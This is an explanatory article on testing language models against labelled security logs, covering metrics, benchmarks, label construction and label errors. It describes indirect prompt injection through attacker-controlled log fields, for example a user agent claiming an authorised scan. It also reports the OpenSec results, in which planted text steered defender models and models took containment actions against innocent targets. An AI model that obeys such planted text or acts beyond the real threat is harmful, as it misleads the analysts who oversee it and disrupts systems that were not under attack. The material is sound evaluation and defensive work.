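# Testing language models on labelled security logs: label errors, leakage and adversarial log fields

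## What a labelled log test is and how a model is scored on it

A security log is a running record of events on a computer system, such as who signed in, which program opened which file, and which address requested which page from a web server. Organisations read their logs to find out whether someone is attacking them, and they increasingly use language models for part of this work. A labelled log test measures how well a model does it. The tester shows the model logs for which somebody already knows whether an attack took place, withholds the answer, and counts how often the model is right.

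The *ground truth* is what actually happened on the system. A *label* is the tester's statement of the ground truth for one *case*. A case is whatever unit the tester chooses to label and score, such as a single event, an alert, a ten-minute window or a whole incident. The score is easy to count, but how much it means depends on how well the labels match the ground truth, whether the logs contain unintended clues to the answer, whether the model has been exposed to the data before, and what happens when an attacker writes into the logs.

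### The logs and their readers

Operating systems log at a very low level. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) uses logs from built-in Linux and Windows tools, which record every read, write and execution by every process, and every network connection a process opens or receives. One five-minute scenario in its data has 1.2 million raw lines. Cloud services add tables of sign-ins and emails, and web servers add one line per request.

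Security logs are too large to read by hand, so detection software picks out suspicious events and raises alerts for analysts in a security operations centre (SOC). *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes how the work is usually divided. Tier 1 analysts do the first sorting of alerts (triage), Tier 2 analysts investigate and escalate incidents, and Tier 3 analysts do forensics and look for attackers who haven't triggered an alert. Most alerts that reach Tier 1 have no link to a real attack. The survey cites a measurement at one large SOC where only about 0.01% of daily alerts did. The share of real attacks among all the cases being judged is called the *base rate*.

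Language models are used at several points in this chain, but unevenly. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026 and collected 15 uses. Interviewees were comfortable using models for summaries and incident reports, and one interviewee's SOC moved from testing model-written report text to using it in production during the study. In threat hunting, analysts describe what they want in plain English and the model turns it into a query for the central log database. For triage, most of the interviewees wanted assistance rather than automation, and one analyst who had tried the models found them too generic for his customers' systems. Interviewees disagreed most about response. A security chief at a company of more than 150,000 employees had already automated the response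 to "impossible traveller" alerts (one account signing in from two distant places within minutes), while an analyst elsewhere thought any automated action was too risky.

These opinions come from people who already had experience with language models, so they are weak evidence of what the models can do, but better evidence of which mistakes cause problems. One manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups as data theft, because large encrypted transfers at night look exactly like data theft to anyone who doesn't know they are backups.

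### An example record

Here is an invented line from the log of an online shop's web server.

```
203.0.113.45 - - [14/Sep/2026:03:12:07 +0000] "GET /products?id=7%27+UNION+SELECT+username,password+FROM+users--+ HTTP/1.1" 200 48211 "https://shop.example/products" "Mozilla/5.0 (X11; Linux x86_64)"
```

The visitor asked for product 7 and added a database command to the product number. The characters `%27` encode a quotation mark. If the shop's software pastes the product number straight into a database query, the quotation mark ends the intended query early, and the text after it makes the database return usernames and passwords as well. This attack is called SQL injection. The status code 200 means that the server sent back a page as normal. If the product page is usually about 6,000 bytes long, a response of 48,211 bytes would suggest that the attack worked, without proving it.

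| Field | Value in the example | Where the text comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Client address | 203.0.113.45 | System-written, from the network connection |
| Identity and user name | two dashes (both empty) | Attacker-controlled when filled in |
| Time | 14 September 2026, 03:12:07 | System-written |
| Request line | GET /products?id=7%27+UNION… | Attacker-controlled |
| Status code | 200 | System-written |
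| Response size | 48211 | System-written |
| Referrer (the page the visitor claims to come from) | https://shop.example/products | Attacker-controlled |
| User agent (the browser the visitor claims to use) | Mozilla/5.0 (X11; Linux x86_64) | Attacker-controlled |

An *attacker-controlled field* is one whose text an outsider can choose, such as the user agent. The response size doesn't qualify, because an attacker can influence it by requesting more data but can't write text there. In the user agent, he can write anything, including a claim that the traffic is an authorised scan and needs no report. A human analyst would probably dismiss that claim, but a language model receives it in the same stream of text as its own instructions and may act on it. Text planted this way in data that a model will read is an *indirect prompt injection*.

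### From raw logs to a score

Suppose the tester runs a private copy of the shop, lets some scripted customers browse it, and launches the attack herself at 03:12. She collects the server's log and cuts it into ten-minute windows, each of which is one case. She uses her notes to label the window from 03:10 to 03:20 "attack" and the windows with only customers "benign". For each window, she sends the model a prompt containing an instruction, the log lines, and the required answer format. The model replies "attack" or "benign", perhaps with a reason, and a short program compares the reply with the label. Anand and colleagues built half of their benchmark, AuditBench, in much the same way. They wrote down the steps of each scenario, carried them out on virtual machines, noted the times, and made the labels from those notes.

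Each comparison ends in one of four ways. An attack that the model calls an attack is a true positive, and an attack that it calls benign is a false negative. A benign case that the model calls an attack is a false positive, and one that it calls benign is a true negative. Take 1,000 windows with these invented results:

| | Model answers "attack" | Model answers "benign" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
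| Label is "attack" | 40 true positives (TP) | 10 false negatives (FN) | 50 |
| Label is "benign" | 95 false positives (FP) | 855 true negatives (TN) | 950 |

The common metrics are all ratios of these four counts.

- Recall is the share of attacks that the model catches: TP / (TP + FN) = 40 / 50 = 0.80.
- The false positive rate is the share of benign cases that the model wrongly calls attacks: FP / (FP + TN) = 95 / 950 = 0.10.
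- Precision is the share of the model's "attack" answers that are right: TP / (TP + FP) = 40 / 135 = 0.30.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 80 / 185 = 0.43.
- The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between answers and labels, from −1 (always wrong) through 0 (no better than chance) to +1 (always right): (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)) = 0.45.

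Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 0.895 here, but a program that always answers "benign" would score 0.95. That program's F1 is zero. However, F1 leaves out true negatives, so a program that always answers "attack" can score highly when most cases are attacks. On a test with 90 attacks and 10 benign cases, its F1 is 0.95. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend MCC because it is high only if the results are good in all four cells. For a program that always gives the same answer, the MCC formula becomes zero divided by zero, which testers usually report as 0.

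No single score stays reliable when the base rate changes, though. On the test, where 5% of cases are attacks, the model's recall of 0.80 and false positive rate of 0.10 give a precision of 0.30. In a queue like the one in the survey, where 0.01% of alerts are attacks, a million alerts would include 100 real ones. With the same recall and false positive rate, the model would catch 80 of them and raise about 100,000 false alarms. Roughly one alarm in 1,250 would be genuine, a precision of 0.0008.

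### Recognition, escalation and resistance

As used so far, all of these metrics measure *recognition*, the system's ability to judge whether something is an attack. A SOC also needs two other things from the system.

*Escalation* means that the system passes the case to a human or starts a response. A model that correctly describes the database attack in the example record, but only puts the description in a weekly digest, has recognised the attack without escalating it. *Resistance* means that an outcome that was correct on the clean log stays correct when someone plants text in it. To test this, the tester shows the model the same window twice, once as the server wrote it and once with a sentence planted in the user agent.

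A model can identify a threat correctly and still respond to it badly. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026), a single-author preprint from January 2026, put four models in charge of responding to a simulated incident that begins with a phishing email and ends in data theft. The defending model could query logs, read emails and alerts, isolate machines, block domains and reset accounts, while a second model played the attacker. Whenever the defenders acted, they had correctly identified the threat. GPT-5.2 acted in all 40 of its episodes, on average at about step 4 of 15, but in 82.5% of them it also took at least one containment action against a target that was not part of the attack. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most restrained of the four, did so in 45% of its episodes.

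Crude planted commands to override the instructions rarely succeeded, but planted text written to fit the incident steered GPT-5.2 in 25% of episodes and the other three models in 15 to 20%. Barnes counted a success for the attacker when the defender used a name, such as a domain, that appeared only in the planted text. Every scenario contains planted text, so there is no version without it for comparison, and these rates only approximate the models' resistance. Forty episodes per model is not many, and newer models have replaced all four, but the results are enough to illustrate that a model's result on one of the three outcomes need not match its results on the others.

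Barnes calls that 82.5% a "false positive rate", but it is the share of episodes with at least one wrong action. The false positive rate in the list above has benign cases in the denominator, so the two figures measure different things and shouldn't be compared directly.

### Kinds of test

Published tests differ mainly in how much of the searching someone has already done for the model.

Multiple-choice questions give the model the most help. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), a project of Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, has 609 questions about logs recorded while malware ran in a sealed environment. A language model drafted the questions and experts checked each one. The model under test scores a point only if it picks all the correct options and nothing else, so an answer that misses one option scores the same as a blank. The models of 2025 got between 23% and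 34% right. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) objects that questions of this type never make the model extract the evidence from raw records itself. That seems right to me for triage and hunting, because the model can see from the options what to look for.

Open questions over a database require the model to do more of the work. For *ExCyTIn-Bench*, Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) staged eight multi-step attacks on a fictional company's cloud account and kept 57 tables of logs. They then drew a graph linking each alert to the things it mentions, such as accounts, addresses and files. Each question gives the model one alert and asks for an item linked to another. The model has to write database queries to follow the chain between them. The test uses 589 of the 7,542 questions produced this way. A correct answer scores 1. A wrong answer gets partial credit if it contains a finding from earlier on the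 path: 0.4 for the last step before the answer, 0.16 for the step before that, and so on. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best average score, 0.606, and GPT-4o averaged 0.293.

In case classification, the model is given an alert with its logs and must decide whether the alert is real, as in the shop example. AuditBench includes this task and three more detailed ones, such as finding stolen files, across 51 scenarios. In their June 2026 paper, Anand and colleagues tested five frontier models and found that they spotted data theft well but elsewhere reported many kinds of innocent activity as attacks, apparently because of odd file names and high volumes. Larger models did not always beat smaller ones. Changing the prompt could also improve one model's results and worsen another's on the same data, so Anand and colleagues advise against using the benchmark as a simple ranking of models.

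In open-ended hunting, the model gets no alert. Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026), in *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, gave five models a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records and asked for the exact times of the malicious events. The best of the five in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly flagged 3.8% of malicious events on average. The scoring explains part of this low figure, because an analyst who found the intrusion but listed only a handful of its events would also score low. The benchmark also sets a pass mark of 50% recall for every category of attacker behaviour, which Opus 4.6 reached in only 5 of 13 categories and the other four models reached in none.

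Simulated response tests also cover what the system does about the attack. *OpenSec* is one, and *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is another, built from disk snapshots of ten compromised cloud machines. The model investigates the disk, writes forensic reports and proposes a repair plan, and three other language models grade the result against 280 checkpoints written by experts. All 23 models scored higher on detection than on planning. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average across the two, at 72.4%, and no model found and fixed everything on any of the ten machines.

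### How often published studies go wrong

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how carefully researchers run experiments of this general sort. It reviews papers from January 2023 to December 2024 at eight leading conferences, four in security and four in software engineering. The reviewers found over 1,000 candidates by keyword search, then checked them by hand. They kept the 72 papers that either test the security of language models or apply the models to a security task, and in which the model is essential to the method.

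They checked each paper for nine pitfalls. Seven bear directly on log tests: labels that a language model produced and nobody verified, test data that leaked into training (which raised F1 in one of their own experiments), clues that correlate with the answer but are unrelated to the task, input cut off for length, a single fixed prompt for every model, conclusions overgeneralized from one model to others, and failure to state the exact model version used. The other two are poisoned training data and training on other models' output.

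Fifteen researchers labelled the papers. Two of them read each paper independently, then met to settle their differences, and a group of ten handled the cases that stayed in dispute. For each pitfall, they could choose present, partly present, likely present, absent, not applicable, or impossible to judge from the text. "Likely present" covers cases such as a public test set that was online before the model's training cutoff, where leakage is plausible but nobody outside the developer can prove it.

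Every one of the 72 papers had at least one pitfall fully or partly present. The papers discussed 15.7% of the pitfalls rated likely or worse. Leakage was present to some degree, or likely, in 47 papers. The most common pitfall, and the easiest to avoid, was failing to identify the model precisely enough for anyone to repeat the work. This occurred in 53 papers, none of which mentioned it.

The review covers language-model security research in general, so the 15.7% figure is not an estimate for log tests. Its six topics include finding and repairing software vulnerabilities, generating secure code and attacking the models, but not log analysis.

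## Constructing the ground truth

The tester who attacked her own shop at 03:12 still had to make four decisions to turn what she knew into labels. She chose a unit to label (the ten-minute window), a source for the labels (her notes), a rule for joining the source to the log (a window is an "attack" if her notes record an attack during it) and a treatment for doubtful cases (she had none). Larger tests involve the same decisions with worse information, and each decision can change a model's score even if the model stays the same.

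### The unit to label

A window labelled "attack", such as 03:10 to 03:20, might hold one malicious request and 400 ordinary ones. A model that answers "attack" for that window because a customer mistyped a password several times still gets full credit. The tester could catch that mistake by labelling single lines, but she would then have to decide how to label every line, including the attacker's harmless first visit to the home page.

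Garcia and Valeros (2023), in *Towards a better labeling process for network security datasets*, describe the same trade-off for recorded network traffic, where a label can apply to a packet, a flow (the packets of one exchange between two computers), an address or a user. Packet labels are the most precise, because an infected computer also sends routine operating-system packets unrelated to the malware. Of the 36 public datasets they compared, 11 had flow labels and none had packet labels. Another 21 had labels only in file names, directory names or accompanying documents, and they found no usable labels in the other four.

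They also knew of no dataset that clearly defined what its labels referred to. Suppose a flow of ICMP messages, which computers use to report network errors, is labelled "port scan". The sender might be malware looking for targets or a harmless computer answering a probe. Someone scoring a model against that label can't tell whether the model should flag the sender as malicious.

Labelling the smallest unit that the source supports is usually best, because a program can derive window labels from line labels but not the reverse.

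Hits and false alarms can also be counted in different units within one test. In AuditBench, Anand and colleagues split long logs into chunks that fit into a model's input. When the task is to judge an alert, an attack scenario counts as one true positive if the model flags any of its chunks, even one that doesn't contain the attack. In a benign scenario, every flagged chunk counts as a separate false positive. In the other three tasks, the false positive rate is calculated over all log lines. One of these tasks has 61,121 lines, so 60 false accusations would give a rate of about 0.1%, which would understate the work for an analyst who had to investigate all 60.

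### Five sources of labels

| Source | What it captures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted attack timeline | Every step the tester ran, with its time | Side effects that nobody wrote down, and most of the variety of real users' behaviour |
| Red-team report (an account by people who attacked a network with permission) | Long attacks by skilled people who adapt as they go | Steps they forgot or thought too minor to mention, and often exact times |
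| Detection rules | Every record that fits a known pattern, at any scale | Attacks that no rule describes; innocent records that fit a rule get the wrong label |
| Analysts' verdicts | Real cases, judged with knowledge of the organisation | Attacks that never raised an alert |
| Labels written by a language model | Large amounts of text, read cheaply | Whatever the labelling model fails to recognise |

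Scripts are popular because they make labelling simple. Guerra, Catania and Veas (2021), in *Datasets are not Enough*, searched 20 years of literature on labelling network traffic and found that the most widely accepted approach was a controlled environment, where the tester already knows what each machine is doing. They object that the resulting traffic lacks much of the detail of real network behaviour. This probably affects the benign cases more than the attacks, because a script can reproduce an attack command exactly, but nobody has a script for the ordinary activity of a few thousand employees.

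Guerra and colleagues also explain why labelling differs from detection. Detectors have to judge all the traffic quickly, while labellers can take as long as they like and leave out traffic outside the dataset's scope. Labellers can also look at what happened afterwards, which makes their labels more accurate, but a label may then depend on something the model never sees.

Of the five sources, only analysts' verdicts routinely include local knowledge. One SOC manager's model kept reporting nightly backups as data theft, but any analyst who knew the backup schedule would label them correctly. However, analysts give verdicts on alerts, so a tester who treats all other records as benign mislabels every attack that the detectors missed, and a model that finds one of those attacks loses points.

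The main danger of using a language model to label logs is that the model under test may make the same errors. If both mistake a backup for theft, the scoring program counts the mistake as a correct answer. This is one reason Evertz and colleagues list unverified model-written labels as a pitfall. Human checking helps, but a person who starts from the model's draft may accept it too readily.

### Joining the source to the log

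The simplest way to join labels to records is to attach each label when a program creates the record. *LEGION* (2026), a benchmark for agents that search a simulated company's logs, does this with a simulator that produces ten types of event, such as sign-ins and emails. The simulator adds a metadata field to each attack event it injects. The software removes this field before inserting the record into the database the agent can search, and keeps the field for scoring, so nobody has to match labels to records afterwards. This works only when the tester's own program writes the records. When a real operating system writes them, the tester has to work out which ones the attack produced.

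Anand and colleagues had to construct the ground truth in two ways, because 25 of their 51 scenarios came from their own lab and 26 from existing data. For the lab scenarios they used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques grouped by purpose ("tactics"), and Atomic Red Team, a public collection of instructions for imitating those techniques. They ran five attack scenarios for each of four tasks, plus five scenarios of ordinary work such as installing software and browsing the web. They did nothing else on the machine during each run, so there was little doubt about which activity their notes described.

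The alert-judging task includes only techniques that clearly indicate a compromised system. Some scenarios add steps to remove any doubt, such as deleting the keys after encrypting sensitive files. Leaving out the borderline cases that take up an analyst's time makes the labels more reliable but the test easier.

The other three tasks needed more than a yes or no:

- For persistence (arranging to keep access to a machine), the answer key holds the name of the technique and the time when the attacker set it up.
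- For lateral movement (using one machine to get into another), it holds the time of the outgoing connection and the identity of the target.
- For data theft, it holds the stolen file's path and name and the time when the data moved.

The remaining 26 scenarios come from OpTC, a very large public collection of system logs from DARPA, the US defence research agency. Its creators published a document with a timeline and descriptions of the attacks. Anand and colleagues first tried the obvious way to match the document to the logs, which was to look up each documented machine and time. This failed because the documented times were often off by seconds. One of their 20-second windows from a busy machine has 7,931 lines, or about 400 per second, so a three-second error would put the match about 1,200 lines from the right place.

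They replaced the lookup with a search by hand:

1. Three researchers read the official document and picked out attacks that fitted one of the four tasks.
2. For each attack, they noted as many as they could find of eight identifiers: the time, file or registry name, process number, process name, network address, port, machine name and user name.
3. They searched the log near the documented time for records that matched these identifiers.
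4. They cut out a window from ten seconds before the matching records to ten seconds after. Some attacks needed longer windows, and two took place within a single second and got shorter ones.
5. Two researchers drew a graph of the activity in each scenario and checked it for the pattern that defines the task, such as a program capable of remote control connecting to another machine.

The last step, the graph check, matters because a window can contain more attack activity than the entry that led the researchers to it. One lateral movement window has nine instances. Without the check, a model that reported an additional instance might have been marked wrong.

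The ten benign OpTC scenarios rest on two kinds of evidence. Five are random one-minute windows from machines that the official document does not link to any attack. The absence of a recorded attack is weaker evidence than an attack label has. For the other five, the researchers ran Velox, an existing attack detector, on logs from before the first day of the attacks and cut a 20-second window around the first appearance of each of five flagged items. These labels are stronger because the red team had not yet started, and the cases are more useful because they resemble the false alarms in a real triage queue.

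### Documented entities or all their neighbours

An attack report lists a few programs, files and addresses. The log connects these to many others, and the tester has to decide which of those to label "malicious" too. In an invented attack on the shop, the attacker tricks the web server into starting a shell (a program that runs typed commands). The shell starts the program `/tmp/x`, which reads the customer database and sends it to an outside address. The drawing leaves out the attacker's first request.

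```
customer A --->  web server ---> shell ---> /tmp/x ---> 198.51.100.9
customer B --->      |                         |
                     v                         v
                access.log               customers.db <--- backup job
                     ^
                     |
                log rotation
```

The report names the shell, `/tmp/x` and the outside address. If the tester labels only these entities as malicious, three of the ten carry that label. If she also labels their direct neighbours, the web server and the customer database bring the total to five. Labelling the neighbours of those neighbours adds both customers, the access log and the backup job. Nine of the ten entities are then labelled malicious, all except the program that tidies up old logs.

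Suppose a narrow model names the three documented entities, and a broad model names those three plus the web server, the customer database and the backup job.

| Entities with the label "malicious" | Narrow model: precision | Narrow model: recall | Broad model: precision | Broad model: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documented only (3) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Plus neighbours one step away (5) | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
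| Plus neighbours two steps away (9) | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The two models' outputs are the same under both sets of labels, but their scores differ. With the strict labels, the narrow model makes no errors and half of the broad model's flags are false positives. With the widest labels, the two models have equal precision and the broad model has twice the recall.

In *HIDBench*, Sun, Tian and colleagues (May 2026) labelled two older DARPA collections, E3 and E5, strictly from the official documentation, following the labelling used for the detectors Velox and Orthrus. They rejected the wider practice of also labelling entities several steps away from the known malicious ones, and call the strict labels harder but more realistic. For a third dataset, NodLink, they used its creators' own labels.

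The strict labels suit a test of language models better than the wider ones, particularly in HIDBench, where the model first picks out suspicious evidence, a program then adds everything within a set number of steps of it, and the model writes its findings from the enlarged graph. If the labels spread equally far, a model could do well by listing everything the program had added. The wider labels do have some merit, because reports are incomplete and some neighbours really are part of the attack. An analyst alerted to the web server will also probably find the shell soon afterwards.

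Strict labelling leaves very few malicious items. In the TRACE part of E3, the ratio of malicious to benign items is about 0.004%. At that ratio, even the largest DARPA part, with 121,263 events, would have about five malicious events, so one disputed label could move recall by 20 percentage points.

The labels also affect how to interpret high precision. On THEIA, another part of E3, GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B both had a precision of 1.000 but an MCC of only 0.250 and 0.216. MCC is roughly the square root of recall when there are no false positives and very few attacks, so the two models found about 6% and 5% of the labelled items. Wider labels would have left their precision at 1.000 and lowered their recall further.

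Labelling actions instead of entities removes part of the difficulty. The customer database doesn't fit either "malicious" or "benign", but the tester can label "`/tmp/x` reads customers.db" as part of the attack and "backup job reads customers.db" as benign. If she has to label entities, she can give the database a separate label such as "affected", so that a model gets credit for reporting the stolen data without having to classify the database as malicious.

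HIDBench's windows also depend on the official report. Sun and colleagues take the attack's start and end from it and add a period as long as the attack on either side, so an attack reported as lasting 20 minutes gives a one-hour window. If the attacker was already active before the reported start, the first steps of the attack fall into the part of the window that is supposed to be benign.

### Detection rules as the answer key

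Detection rules are attractive as labels because a program can apply them to any number of records. Sigma is an open format for writing such rules, with a large public repository that volunteers maintain. This is a shortened, invented example:

```
title: Encoded PowerShell command
detection:
  selection:
    Image|endswith: '\powershell.exe'
    CommandLine|contains: '-EncodedCommand'
  condition: selection
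```

The rule matches every record in which PowerShell, Windows' scripting program, starts with an option that hides the command in encoded form. Attackers use this option, but so do some administrators' tools. PowerShell also accepts the abbreviation `-enc` for this option, which the rule would miss.

*Cyber Defense Benchmark*, the open-ended hunting test from April 2026, derives its correct answers from Sigma rules. Chona and colleagues started with a public collection's recordings of 106 attack procedures, which cover 86 ATT&CK sub-techniques. They shifted the times, disguised the names and combined 105 of the procedures into 26 simulated campaigns. No model found every malicious event in any run.

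Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, finding 3.8% of the events that the benchmark counted as malicious based on the rules. Three kinds of fault could make this figure differ from the share of the attack that the model found.

A labelling rule may miss a malicious event, such as a command in which the attacker types `-enc`. A model that correctly flags the command then gets no credit, and a test that penalises false alarms would lower its score. A rule may also match an innocent event, and a model that correctly ignores that event loses recall.

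Redundant matches could have a much larger effect. Suppose an attack has 20 steps. Nineteen leave one record each, and the last, a noisy search through the system's settings, leaves 481. The rules mark all 500 records. A model that identifies every step and submits one record for each has found 20 of the 500, a recall of 4%. If the tester calculates recall for each step and averages the results, the same answer scores 95%.

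A later run of the benchmark suggests that the choice of unit can greatly change a model's score. Simbian, the security software company that released the benchmark, tested 11 models and announced that Opus 4.6 detected on average 46% of the attack evidence per tactic. *Why AI isn't ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*, an article from the security conference Black Hat MEA, lists a coverage score of 0.46 for the same model, which found 4.49% of the flags. For GPT-5 the figures were 0.17 and 2.24%. The article doesn't define coverage, but if it is an average over tactics, that would explain much of the gap, because a tactic with thousands of near-identical records would count no more than a tactic with three.

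Even the higher figure, 46%, means that the best model missed more than half of the evidence. Black Hat MEA also reports that some models treated the task as finished and stopped before using all 50 queries, a failure that relabelling would not fix. Still, "found 4% of the malicious records" and "found 46% of the evidence per tactic" would give a buyer quite different expectations. Simbian, which sells security software, has a commercial interest in arguing that a language model needs extra software around it to be a dependable defender.

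Rule-derived labels have a further limit in hunting, because hunters mostly look for attackers who have not set off an alert, and an answer key made from alert rules is least likely to include those attackers. If the key is simply the list of rule matches, a program that runs the same rules will score 100%. The quality of the rules is also uncertain. Virkud, Wang and Bates (2026) studied the Sigma repository because, they wrote, nobody systematically understood how contributors develop or vet crowdsourced rules, even though commercial security vendors often rely on such rules.

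A tester who labels records with rules can reduce the effect of label errors. She can group the matching records by attack step and count a step as found once the model submits any of its records. She can also have a person check a sample of the submissions scored as wrong, to see how many are attacks that no rule covers.

### Cases that the evidence cannot settle

Some cases stay doubtful however good the source of the labels is. One is a failed attack, such as a database command that the shop's server rejects with an error. Another is a scan by a company the owner hired, which may look exactly like a hostile scan in the log. The tester can settle both by definition, for instance by counting every attempt as an attack and treating authorised scans as a separate class. She then needs to give the model the same definitions, or it will lose points for using different ones.

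Other cases are doubtful because the decisive record is missing. Leaving them out makes the test easier than real log analysis, and forcing them into the nearest class adds label noise. The benchmark *SecLog-Bench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) gives them their own label. The model receives part of a known attack and must classify the attack's progress as preparation, execution, result or "stage unclosed", which means the evidence doesn't support any of the other three.

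Their example is a web request that contains the command `cat /etc/passwd`, which prints a system's list of accounts, and that received a status code of 200. The application log shows that the request arrived, but not that the command ran. If the operating system's log also shows the command running, and the network traffic shows a reply containing account records, the right answer is "result".

SecLog-Bench uses the same question every time and varies the evidence, whereas *ExCyTIn-Bench* generates thousands of different questions from a graph of alerts. Wang and colleagues built 29 repeatable attack scenarios and collect operating-system logs, application logs and network traffic during each run. Small add-ons to the running software also record which process wrote each log line, where each request begins and ends, and which addresses the network translated. The researchers use these details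 to link a web request to the processes and connections it caused, without relying on timestamps alone. They then arrange the linked records into a chain of actions and divide it into windows, each covering one stretch of the attack.

Rules gave each window a preliminary label, which two people checked independently. The final set has 216 windows, 54 for each of the four labels. The reviewers agreed on 198 windows (91.67%) and settled the rest by discussion. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.89. With four equally common labels, chance agreement is about 0.25, so kappa is (0.917 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.89. However, both reviewers were checking the same preliminary label, so some of their agreement may come from a shared tendency to accept it.

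Each label describes what the evidence in a window supports rather than what actually happened, so a window from a successful attack still counts as "unclosed" if it contains nothing decisive. This keeps labels from depending on later events, but makes the correct label depend on exactly what the model receives. The reviewers judged the full evidence for each window, while the model gets a compressed version. If compression removes the only record that proves a result, "unclosed" becomes the correct answer and the official label is wrong.

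The extra label exposed a weakness that a test with only the three definite stages would have missed. All eight models, which the researchers ran in May and June 2026, gave a definite stage to at least half of the unclosed windows. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, got 44.4% of all windows right, compared with 25% for guessing. On a subset of 96 windows, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 29% to 50% when it received the same compressed evidence grouped by linked actions instead of as a flat list, so the scores partly reflect how the evidence was prepared. Every window comes from an attack, so these figures don't measure false alarms.

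SecLog-Bench also scores the model's reasoning, using reference explanations that language models helped write. GPT-5.5 received each window's evidence and label and drafted an explanation. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged possible errors, and a person confirmed or revised every draft. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the drafts may have anchored the reviewers. They also had people judge the tested models' reasoning in 44 windows without seeing the automated scores, and these judgments matched the scores 89% of the time. But those people saw the reference explanations, so their agreement doesn't test whether the explanations themselves are sound. A better check would be to have an expert explain a sample of windows without seeing any draft, then compare those explanations with the reference ones.

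### The labelling record

Garcia and Valeros recommend that every dataset come with the configuration file that assigned its labels, so that other people can reproduce them. A test for language models should also record the decisions people made by hand and the rules added by the scoring program, so that someone starting from the raw logs can arrive at the same labels. For the invented test of 1,000 windows from the shop, the record could look like this.

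| Item | Entry for the shop test |
|---|---|
| Meaning of "attack" | Any attempt to read or change data without permission, successful or not |
| Unit and count | Ten-minute windows; 50 attack, 950 benign |
| Source of attack labels | The tester's script and her notes of when each step ran |
| Basis for benign labels | Private server; only the scripted customers and the tester could reach it |
| Joining rule | A window is "attack" if it has a request from the tester's attack machine within two seconds of a time in her notes |
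| Spread of the label | Single requests first, then the window that contains them; no other requests inherit the label |
| Doubtful cases | Three attacks ran across a window boundary; both windows count as attack |
| People | One labeller; a second person relabelled 100 windows without seeing the first labels and disagreed on two |
| Rules and models used | None (otherwise their exact versions, the prompts, and what a person checked) |
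| What the labeller saw and the model does not | Her notes and the shop's database log |
| Counting rule | One answer and one point per window |
| Version | Labels 1.1, 20 September 2026; one window corrected since 1.0 |

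## Finding label errors and measuring what they do to the score

A labelling record lets other people repeat the labelling, including its mistakes. Finding those mistakes requires checking the raw data, which researchers seldom do. In *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024) reviewed 38 papers that used seven well-known network intrusion datasets and found that few of the researchers had examined the underlying traffic. Flood and colleagues inspected the traffic by hand and found six recurring faults, including wrong labels and unclear ground truth.

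### The faults in CICIDS2017

At least five papers have published corrections to CICIDS2017, one of the seven datasets. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity made the dataset by attacking a test network over five days while programs imitated ordinary users. It has over 2.8 million flows, each labelled benign or as one of 14 kinds of attack. Each flow is a row of about 80 statistics, such as duration and packet sizes. Because of this format, and because the published scores come from older classifiers, the scores are weak evidence of how well a language model reads logs. The label errors are still useful to study because they arose in matching a list of attacks to a stream of events, which is a step in every log test.

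Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021), in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, found several faults by reading the source code of CICFlowMeter, the program that turned recorded packets into flows. A TCP connection ends when each side has sent a FIN packet to show that it has finished sending. CICFlowMeter closed the flow at the first FIN, so the few packets that followed became a separate flow with the original connection's label. These meaningless fragments make up 25.9% of the dataset. Some of them also caused the program to swap the source and destination of the next flow. Because the labelling rule depended on that direction, some attack flows were labelled "benign".

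The rule was crude because it labelled any flow between an attacker's address and a victim's address during an attack as that attack, whatever the flow contained. Many of these flows carry no data from the attacker. In the botnet traffic, for example, the controller rejected two out of three connections from infected machines, but the rejected connections are still labelled "Bot". The published attack times were also imprecise, so Engelen and colleagues had to adjust them to reproduce the labels.

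Relabelling could not fix one other fault. The dataset's creators used an outdated version of the DoS Hulk tool, which is supposed to tie up a web server by keeping each connection open for about two minutes. This version sent the server a request to close the connection instead, so the attack had no effect.

Engelen and colleagues fixed CICFlowMeter, regenerated the flows from the packet recordings, and gave a separate label, "Attempted", to attack flows in which the attacker sent no data. In all, they rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the original flows. They trained a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) on 75% of each version of the dataset and tested it on the rest, counting "Attempted" flows as benign.

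| Class | Flows, original | Flows, corrected | F1, original | F1, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Web brute force | 1,507 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| Port scan | 158,842 | 159,023 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Weighted average of all classes | – | – | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The average doesn't show the change because benign flows and a few very large attack classes make up most of it. The new figure for cross-site scripting is uncertain because a quarter of 27 flows is about seven test cases.

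Corrections can contain errors too. The paper's table gives 447,362 "Attempted" flows, but that is exactly how many flows the benign class lost when the fragments were joined. The losses in the attack classes add up to about 9,100, so the printed total is probably a mistake.

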